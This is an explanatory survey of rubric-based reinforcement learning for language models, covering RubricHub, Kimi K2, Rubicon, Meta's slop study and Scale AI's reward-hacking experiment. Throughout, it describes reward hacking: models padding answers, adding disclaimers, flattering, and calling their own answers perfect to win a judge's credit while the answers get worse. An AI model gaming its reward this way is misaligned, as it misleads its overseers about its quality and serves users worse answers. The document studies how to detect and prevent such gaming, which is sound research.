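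On the validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 halfway through training, then fell to 0.629 near the end. Training had probably become unstable, since the answers also became less varied and eventually longer. Reward hacking seems unlikely because the reward itself fell. A developer who saved only the final model would have had a worse model than the original.

The gain at the halfway point is also uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the best of ten saved versions using the same 81 prompts they used to measure the gain. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. The number of answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30 with the first judge, but only from 25 to 26 with the second.

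The answers improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria for content and factual accuracy remained unmet. The categories come from a keyword search over a small sample of answers, so this is only a rough pattern. It is plausible, though, because learning to use the right headings is much easier for a small model than learning new facts.

### RubricHub: the same rubrics as filter and reward

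*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities, used one collection of rubrics both as rewards and to filter training data. The rubrics cover about 110,000 questions on medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, were given a reference answer and drafted criteria, and a model merged the drafts. To make the rubrics harder, a model then compared two very good answers and added criteria that might distinguish them. The rubrics for medicine and writing have more than 30 criteria on average.

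In the filtering stage, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each sampled question. The team kept the best answer if it scored more than 60% of the available points and otherwise dropped the question. This produced 30,000 examples for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base. In the second stage, the team used the weighted share of criteria met as the reward for reinforcement learning and trained separately for each of the five subjects.

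| Test | Base model | Filter only | Reward only | Filter, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| IFEval | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| IFBench (harder instructions) | 16.4 | 21.4 | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.2 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| Creative writing | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 |

Combining the filtered examples with the reward did best on every test, although on GPQA-Diamond it scored barely higher than the reward alone. Fine-tuning first helped most on IFBench, where it added 14 points.

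The "filter only" column overstates the filter's effect, because the model was also learning to imitate GPT-5.1. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on a single GPT-5.1 answer per question gave a HealthBench score of 43.6, and choosing the best of twelve raised it to 48.8. If this experiment used the same base model, as seems likely, imitation accounts for about 21 points and choosing among the answers for about 5. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested only one cutoff, 0.6, so the results don't show whether it was a good choice.

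Rubric content made a large difference. When the team replaced Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics with its own for the same medical questions, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics are also much longer, which probably helps on a test that rewards covering many details. Adding penalties for faults lowered the score from 66.2 to 63.2. The team attributes this drop to the judge's poor accuracy in grading negative criteria, and used only positive ones in the main experiments.

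The final model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, GPT-5 scored 85.7 and the smaller final model scored 58.5. The HealthBench result therefore shows how much training on rubrics can raise a score on a rubric-based test, but it is weak evidence of general ability.

Creative writing was the only test in the table on which filtering alone beat the reward alone, by 66.9 to 62.9. The two scored almost the same with a 4-billion-parameter model, so the difference may be noise. But good prose has qualities that are hard to put into a checklist, and a model can learn some of them by imitating good examples.

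## Kimi K2 and Meta's writing study: rubrics for matters of taste

The RubricHub team gave its judge more than 30 criteria for a typical writing task. In July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters. For open-ended requests, K2 instead compared its own answers using a few broad criteria, together with rubrics that Moonshot's data team had written for particular kinds of request.

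### How Kimi K2 judged its own answers

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2 writes several answers to a request, then judges them itself by comparing them in pairs and ranking them. K2 first learned to judge during fine-tuning, from public and in-house collections of human preferences. It uses three sets of criteria.

| Set | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Core | Clarity and relevance; conversational fluency and engagement; an objective, grounded tone |
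| Prescriptive | No opening compliment to the user or the question; no explanation of why the answer is good or how it meets the request |
| Written by people | Criteria for particular kinds of request |

Moonshot added the prescriptive rules to stop reward hacking, because flattery and self-justification can raise the score a judge gives without improving the answer. Meta's researchers later saw self-justification in their instruction-following experiments, when their model began to call its own answers perfect.

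The criteria have no numerical weights. Moonshot can mark some of them as mandatory, but K2 may still weigh them against its "internal priors", meaning the preferences it already has. This implicit aggregation gives K2 a lot of freedom as the judge. If it favors ornate prose, nothing in the core criteria clearly forbids such prose, and developers can't correct the preference by lowering a weight.

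Ranking always puts some answer first, so training has something to reinforce even when every answer is poor. The all-or-nothing rewards described earlier can leave a group of answers with no training signal. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top answer is good enough, so it can't supply a cutoff for a filter.

### Using checkable tasks to correct the judge

A judge trained only before reinforcement learning could become less accurate as the model's answers change. Moonshot therefore keeps training the judge on K2's latest answers to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. For example, the judge might prefer a fluent solution ending in 42 to a clumsy one ending in 36. If the answer key gives 36, training makes the judge less likely to favor a solution for its fluency.

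Moonshot expects training the judge on tasks with answer keys to improve its verdicts on subjective tasks too. That is plausible for errors common to both kinds of task, such as mistaking a confident tone for a sound argument. It's harder to see how an answer key could correct the judge's judgments of humour or empathy. The training keeps the judge calibrated on correctness, but Moonshot gives no experiment that isolates its effect on matters of taste.

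K2 did well on tests of open-ended answers at the time. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a language model judged K2 the winner in 85.0% of comparisons. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall, and first among open models, on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. The votes are better evidence because they come from people, but they reflect everything that went into K2, not only this reward.

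### The rule behind the overconfidence

Moonshot warns that its scheme "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. It blames two rules, one of which bans disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". However, the two prescriptive rules printed in the same appendix contain no such ban. They forbid praise for the user and praise for the answer.

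The other is a preference for decisive answers, which does appear in the printed criteria. Under clarity and relevance, an answer should offer a single, well-defined choice when the user expects one. If a user asks whether to fix a mortgage rate for two years or five, "five years" meets this criterion. An answer explaining that the choice depends on whether the user expects to move may fail it, although it is better advice.

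This rule is the most likely source of the problem among those Moonshot printed, though it may have used others. The judge may also have applied the rule against self-justification to any comment on the answer's quality, including an expression of doubt. In that case, a rule meant to stop boasting would also have discouraged honesty about uncertainty. Checkable tasks offer only partial protection, because they penalise confident wrong answers but don't cover questions with several defensible answers.

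### A bank of 10,000 rubrics

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang et al., August 2025) described a much larger collection. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, assembled more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both together. Some covered a whole type of task and others a single prompt. Each criterion had a weight and a description of each score level.

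The team found that using a single rubric made reward hacking more likely, but adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. It tested each set of rubrics before using it in training. It also filtered the prompts by having the starting model answer them and keeping those whose answers scored in the middle of the range. The model has little left to learn from prompts it already answers well, while very low scores may mean the prompt is faulty.

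Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on just over 5,000 examples in two stages. They taught instruction-following first, then creative and social tasks, because training on strict instructions and creative tasks together had often lowered overall performance.

### Vetoes and flattened credit

In the early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team looked through answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a separate rubric to detect them. An answer that fails this rubric can lose the reward from every other criterion. The team says this prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs and allowed longer training.

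The paper describes the veto in words. *CARE* (2026), a later method that uses the same kind of veto, gives a formula:

reward = weighted score × check₁ × check₂ × …

Each check is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. *CARE* uses such checks only for criteria added to counter reward hacking, and leaves general qualities such as logical coherence in the weighted sum. Yu and colleagues apply a less strict veto to essential criteria, since a single borderline verdict only lowers the reward.

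Huang and colleagues also award less credit for further improvement on a criterion once an answer meets it well. They give no formula, so the rule in this example is invented. A judge scores two stories from 1 to 5 on three equally weighted criteria, and each point above 3 counts as half a point.

| Story | Voice | Ideas | Language | Plain sum | Flattened sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 |
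| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 3.5 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 10.5 |

The two stories have the same plain sum, but the balanced story has the higher flattened sum. Raising story A's language score from 2 to 3 adds a full point, while raising one of story B's scores from 4 to 5 adds only half a point. Flattening is useful for style because many good qualities become faults in excess. A model that keeps getting full reward for more vivid detail has a strong incentive to fill every sentence with it.

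The team also lists a nearly opposite rule, which stretches the differences between high-scoring answers so that training can separate good ones from very good ones. Both rules can make sense in one system if they apply to different tasks or at different steps, but they would partly cancel out if applied to the same scores.

### What the rubric bank achieved

The trained model, called Rubicon-preview, improved on six of seven tests and got slightly worse on IFEval.

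| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 |
| Judgemark (judging creative writing) | 56.20 | 69.20 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| IFEval | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| Collie (writing under constraints) | 35.77 | 40.27 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.68 | 60.79 |
| Average | 65.29 | 70.50 |

The average rose by 5.2 points, which put the model 2.4 points above the far larger DeepSeek-V3. Without Judgemark, which measures how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes, the average gain is 3.9 points. Language models also score the creative-writing and emotional-intelligence tests, so the gains on those tests may partly reflect preferences that the judges share.

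One of the team's style rubrics leaves much to the judge's interpretation. It describes a "plain narrative" with restrained emotion, concrete physical detail and short sentences. The judge scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5 each, on the guiding principle that the answer should "feel right". Any hint of artificiality counts as a significant failure.

The paper illustrates the style with the trained model's reply to a question about when it had felt most alive. The reply, titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", begins with an alpine wind that "ceased its whisper". Many readers would call this neither plain nor free of cliché. In the Meta study described next, the researchers gave a whispering wind as an example of the poor similes their untrained model wrote. The rubric bans artificiality without defining it, so the judge could reward a phrase that other readers would mark down.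 OpenAI later had a style reward go wrong in ChatGPT, which a later section covers.

### Judges that preferred the AI's version

Meta's study began with the judge. Its researchers published a post in September 2026 about "AI slop", a common name for fluent but poor machine-written text, and a full account in October. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. They asked for roughly the original length because models without a length limit wrote up to three times as much and scored higher for it.

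Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judge saw the original and the AI's replacement in both orders and said which was better. It preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. These percentages match 33 and 44 out of 52, the number of sections in the study's small test collection, so each probably comes from about 50 pairs. With that many pairs, 63.5% is barely distinguishable from an even split, but 84.6% is far above it.

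Adding a standard rubric raised the judge's preference for the AI's version to 100%. A model read the rest of the paper and wrote four to six weighted criteria for the missing section, and the judge scored each version from 0 to 10 on each criterion.

The instructions for writing the rubric largely explain this. They called for the concrete claims, methods, results or earlier work that a strong section must convey. The criteria therefore rewarded sections that packed in material from all over the paper, which models do readily. The original authors had left out much of that material because it belonged in other sections. Li and colleagues describe the AI's sections as miniature versions of the whole paper.

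Calling these verdicts wrong assumes that the originals were better, and the study didn't have people compare the two. The team also used a language model, Muse Spark 1.1, to choose the 13 papers in its small collection. The model rated 400 papers for writing quality, and the team kept the highest-rated. Some of the AI's sections may have been better than the originals, but it is hard to believe that all of them were, so the result for the standard rubric is strong evidence against that rubric.

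### Realigning the rubrics to expert writing

Li and colleagues did not edit the criteria for each paper. They had a model revise the general instructions from which another model writes the rubrics, using expert writing as the standard:

1. Generate rubrics for a set of missing sections, and score the original and the AI's version on each.
2. Subtract the AI's average score from the experts' average to get a gap.
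3. Give a second model the current instructions, the gap, the scores, and the judge's brief reasons, with the worst failures first.
4. Have this model rewrite the instructions to widen the gap, within a fixed length so that it can't simply keep adding rules.
5. Repeat, and keep the best version.

In the first trial, the team used eight papers for this process and held back five. On the held-back papers, the experts' average score minus the AI's went from −4.2 points to +2.76 in the fifth round. Most of the change came from lower scores for the AI's sections, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' average rose only from 3.4 to 5.0. These final averages differ by 2.3, not 2.76, so they may come from a different round. Picking the best of seven rounds on only 20 held-back sections probably inflates the result a little, but not enough to explain a swing of nearly seven points.

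The revised instructions give 35% to 40% of the weight to keeping within the section's purpose, 25% to 30% to selective synthesis, 15% to 20% to conciseness, and 10% to 15% to precise detail. They also require the rubric writer to put the boundary rules into every criterion and to cap a criterion's score at 5 out of 10 for a single violation. Although nobody asked for a veto, the effect is close to one, because a section with one misplaced detail can't score above 5 overall if the judge applies the cap throughout.

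The instructions also reflect a particular taste in abstracts, with no methods, no list of datasets and no results more specific than broad gains. Many computer scientists want those details in an abstract. The instructions describe what separated eight well-rated papers from one model's imitations, which isn't the same as what experts in general consider good.

Li and colleagues tested whether the rubrics measure quality by applying them to papers of high, medium and low writing quality. The human authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for the best papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the weakest. The lead grew with writing quality, as it should if the rubrics measure quality. But even the weakest group outscored GPT-5.6, although judges had preferred the model's sections to those of highly rated authors. GPT-5.6 may write worse sections than weak human authors, or the rubrics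 may partly reward differences between human and model text that have nothing to do with quality.

### What training on the new rubrics achieved

The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using a larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round of training, it built a second set of rubrics aimed at the remaining faults and trained on both sets. It kept a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 judged the final tests. The scores below are scaled so that the original authors get 10 on every set, so a model can score more than 10.

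| Writer | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

In the first round, the model trained on one set of rubrics. Its score on that set rose by 2.9 points, its score on the second set fell by 3.4, and its score on the third did not change. The second round reversed the drop and raised the score on the set the model had never trained on by 1.2 points.

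Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, which puts their model first. But its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 comes entirely from the first set, which it was trained on. The two tie on the third set. On the second set, GPT-5.6, Opus 5.5 and even the untrained Qwen model all outscored the human authors, so a rubric fitted to the faults of one model doesn't necessarily give experts higher scores than other models.

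The team repeated the method for stories and Wikipedia articles, with one round of training each. The expert stories came from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and the expert articles had passed Wikipedia's own quality reviews, so the team didn't rely on a model to choose them. On stories, Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model scored 6.8. On Wikipedia articles, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The team thinks that either the judge used in training or the model itself was too weak for this task.

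The story result depends on the same rubrics the model trained on, and a count of the text's surface features is less favorable.

| Feature of the stories | Human authors | Untrained | Trained on the rubric | Trained on the rubric and a code check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length (words) | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
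| Overall match with human text | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric nearly tripled the rubric score but moved the prose slightly further from the human authors' on these measures. Sentences went from too short to far too long. Li and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a score from a small program that measures such features, which brought the measurements back towards the human figures without lowering the rubric score. It makes little sense to have a judge score features of style that a program can measure exactly.

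### How far 38 human judgements go

When the study came out, co-author Jason Weston announced that the team had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence is 38 blind comparisons between the trained and the untrained Qwen model. On sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model 16 times and the untrained one twice. On stories, the count was 19 to 1 for the trained model.

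The samples are small, but the preferences are lopsided enough that chance is a poor explanation. Even allowing for sampling error, the true preference rate is probably above about 65% for papers and 75% for stories. The training clearly changed the model in a way these readers liked, and they knew the papers better than anyone else could.

A bigger weakness is that all the judges were the study's own authors, who knew what kind of writing the training was meant to produce. Hiding the labels helps less when judges can recognize one version by its habits, such as cramming in results from the whole paper or writing sentences twice as long. The comparisons also don't include a human original or a leading model, so they support the claim that the method improved a 27-billion-parameter model, but not that its writing matches an expert's. To test that, outside readers would have to compare its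 writing with the original sections.

### Disagreement, bias and vague wording

These cases involve three troubles that are easy to confuse because each can show up as a score that looks wrong to somebody.

Sometimes people disagree, for example about where methods belong in an abstract, so there is no single right score. Diederich's essay markers and the physicians who applied HealthBench's criteria often disagreed too. More capable judges don't remove this disagreement. A developer can choose whose taste to reward or average many readers' scores, but should not use such criteria as vetoes.

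In other cases the judge consistently rewards the wrong thing. Meta's standard rubric gave the same verdict every time, so averaging repeated scores would have changed nothing. Aich and colleagues take the distinction between reliability and validity from educational testing, where a reliable score is repeatable and a valid score measures what it should. The remedy for an invalid score has to come from outside the judge, such as the expert writing Meta used or the answer keys Moonshot used.

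A rubric's wording can also leave the judge to supply its own standard, as "feel right" does. Aich and colleagues list subjective language among nine ways in which a rubric can fail. They damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight of these ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Asking a model to proofread the criteria is therefore a weak safeguard. Giving examples for each score level leaves less to the judge but fixes one person's taste more firmly.

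Agreement figures can help distinguish these problems, but Meta's study includes only some of them. Before realignment, the judges preferred the expert's section in at most 36.5% of pairs. The researchers reported totals for their own preferences, but not how often two of them agreed about the same pair. If every reader had the same independent chance of preferring the trained model, the totals would imply that two readers agree about 80% of the time on papers and 90% on stories. Those estimates are optimistic because the readers were colleagues with a shared idea of slop, and because one version was usually much weaker, whereas readers would agree less often about two good drafts.

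The judges also disagreed with one another when they used the same realigned rubrics. Stronger judges scored the human stories and Wikipedia articles above Muse Spark 1.1's, while Qwen3.5-27B scored Muse Spark's higher, by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia articles. On papers, all four judges scored the human writing higher by similar amounts. Having several outside readers score the same stories would show whether Qwen's scores missed something that people reliably see or reflected one side of a real difference in taste.

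## Scale AI's 2026 experiment: when the score rises and the answers get worse

A rubric score can rise during training because the answers have improved, because the judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. A year after Gunjal and colleagues developed their rubric rewards at Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the same company designed an experiment to tell these causes apart, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

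### One judge for training, three to check it

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. It trained the model twice in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b, and changed nothing else. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose verdicts did not affect the training, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Finally, the three models compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

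When these checkers reject a criterion that the training judge credited, the judge probably made an error. When they prefer the trained model's answers using the rubric but the original model's answers without it, the rubric itself is probably flawed.

On the untrained model's answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of the checkers on 92% of verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its errors were usually too lenient. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts wrongly credited a criterion and only 4.4% wrongly rejected one. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the team considered but didn't use, wrongly gave credit in 37% of its medical verdicts. The same model gave the highest of the three HealthBench scores in *MeditronFO*, so leniency probably raised that score a lot.

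The team also compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The checkers' macro F1 ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored only 76.3 and 74.5, so when all three checkers overrule it, they are probably right. But gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as its checkers, so when they overrule it, it is much less clear which verdict is wrong.

### The exploitation rate

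Every 25 training steps, the team collected answers to 300 test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three checkers reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three checkers reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2. All three checkers reject the one weighted 3, and two of them reject the one weighted 2. The rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, because a rejection must be unanimous to count.

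| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the checkers unanimously rejected about two-thirds of what the judge counted as new progress. When the team repeated this run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a more capable model was no less prone to the problem.

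The rise in the rate is better evidence of reward hacking than its level. Answers vary from one check to the next, so a judge that makes mistakes will by chance wrongly credit some with newly passing a criterion, even if the model has learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. The flat rates under gpt-oss-120b may therefore reflect ordinary judging errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses a similar measure called the overclaim fraction, also distinguishes a judge's fixed bias from a growing gap. But part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini could come from real progress running out, leaving mostly mistakes among the new credits.

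Each setting had only one full training run, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rates would vary between repeat runs. But the upward trend appeared in two subjects and at three model sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria and a different judge, showed a similar pattern. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues say the model trained with the weak judge lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their published scores is 19%. That model still finished well above its starting point, so the weak judge had rewarded real improvement as well as false improvement.

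### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, the judge wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the judge and the checkers and described in one sentence why the judge was wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into types.

One criterion in the medical rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how each kind of error could lead to credit for this criterion.

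| Error | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass (no mention of dilution) |
| The judge credits something the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy (the judge fills in the cause) |
| The judge matches the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | A woman's blood changes in many ways during pregnancy |

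These shares are rough because the types overlap. For example, an answer that makes the main claim but omits the required reason could fit the first or second row equally well, and the team puts it in the second.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model being trained seems to have found more opportunities to exploit the same kinds of error rather than new kinds.

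Splitting compound criteria seems like an obvious improvement because in a third of all the cases, the answer met one requirement but missed another joined to it. The judge's instructions already said to give credit only if every part was met. Asking about one criterion at a time doesn't seem to be enough either, since agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points when the team tried it on the medical verdicts. OpenAI's propositions for refusals were both separate and very narrow, and the narrowness may matter more.

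### A better judge and a worse answer

In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the judge and the checkers largely agreed, so it should have been one of the safest runs. The checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
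|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. According to all three checkers, completeness improved but overall quality got worse.

In the comparison without a rubric, the checkers still had detailed instructions. They had to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and mark an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. Different instructions might have produced a smaller margin.

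The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. The scale is based on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer will tend to score lower even if the same proportion of its claims is wrong. The team's figures suggest that this happened. When the model met more of the criteria about what to include, it made more incorrect claims, but the share of its claims that were incorrect barely changed, though the patient still has more false claims to read. No physicians or patients compared the answers, and they might have valued the extra detail more than the checkers did.

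Quality fell much less with a stronger judge. In ratings that cover all four runs and differ slightly from the table, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Quality fell most in the run whose answers grew the most (to 4.1 times their original length) and least in the run whose answers grew the least (to 1.6 times). Even in that run, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

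### Presence and absence criteria

To find out why, the team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Absence criteria check that an answer avoids faults, such as incorrect statements. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

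| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: facts, lists and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence: style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence: no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence: other faults to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers improved most, by 35 points, yet the checkers' safety rating fell slightly. A model can very easily learn to end every answer by advising the user to see a doctor, but that advice doesn't correct a mistake earlier in the answer.

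The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria. Suppose the criteria have equal weight, and the model adds a paragraph with two required facts and one false claim. The model gains 2/26 of the reward for the facts and loses at most 1/26 for the false claim. If the answer already contained an error, the model loses nothing more, because each criterion is marked only as met or not met. The untrained model met the criteria against incorrect statements only 36% of the time, so in many answers further errors would not lower the reward.

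Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way it might be misleading or padded. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this imbalance by having a model raise the weights of absence criteria until an answer that breaks one loses at least as many points as it could gain by adding content. However, heavier penalties only help if the judge can recognise faults reliably, which was a problem for the RubricHub team.

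Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, which would have tested the cause directly. They point to HealthBench, where absence criteria make up 22.5% of the weight and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. But the model had trained on the RubricHub rubrics, and the checkers gave this rating without seeing HealthBench's criteria, so HealthBench's balance can't explain the smaller fall. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

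*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examined the incentive more directly by editing answers instead of training a model. The team altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases so that they imitated the habits of trained models. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by only about one point, so larger changes in reward are unlikely to be noise. Adding a needless medical test was penalized only when the rubric described what would count as a failure.

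### The theory of omitted goals

Economists have studied a similar problem in the workplace. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people shift their effort towards the tasks an employer can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically for AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several features of the world, resources are too limited to maximise all of them, and the reward counts only some.

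If such a system settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still raise the reward by reducing an omitted feature a little and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. The site starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and variety and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below 0. The total may rise to 20 at first, as the values even out. But the reward keeps increasing until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach 0, which lowers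 the total to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Roughly, continuing to change the world in any direction must eventually use up the available resources or make things worse, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this is the wrong test. A feature may reach its minimum before the result is worse than the starting point, so the main condition doesn't guarantee harm by itself. It also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although rewarding the wrong thing can do harm in those cases too.

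Neth proposes a simpler condition. If some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start, pursuing the reward for long enough will make things worse.

Conciseness in Scale's experiment fits this condition well. Few of the criteria rewarded brevity, and training lowered the conciseness score from 5.71 out of 7 to 2.80. The lowest score is for an answer whose information is buried in padding, and most readers would probably like such an answer less than the original.

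Correctness fits less well, because the rubrics did reward it slightly and it doesn't compete with completeness for a fixed resource. A model with enough knowledge could write a long answer with no errors, but this model made more errors because it made more claims.

The theory also assumes that the reward measures the included features accurately, so it doesn't cover the judge errors. It describes the result of unlimited optimisation, while Scale stopped after five passes through the prompts and applied a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The theory gives a good reason to expect neglected qualities to get worse, but it can't predict by how much in a given run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the reward during optimisation can avoid the loss, at least in theory, and the methods in the next section try something similar with rubrics.

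### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Calculating the exploitation rate takes verdicts from three leading models on every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also looked for a signal that needs only the model in training:

1. Show the model a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives these answers while the rubric is in its prompt. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, and it is closer to zero for likelier text.
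3. Calculate the same average with the rubric removed from the prompt.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

They call the difference the self-internalization gap. If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7 and the other stays the same, the gap narrows to −0.2, which means the model now writes more as it would if it could see the criteria. When the gap stops narrowing, it may be time to stop training.

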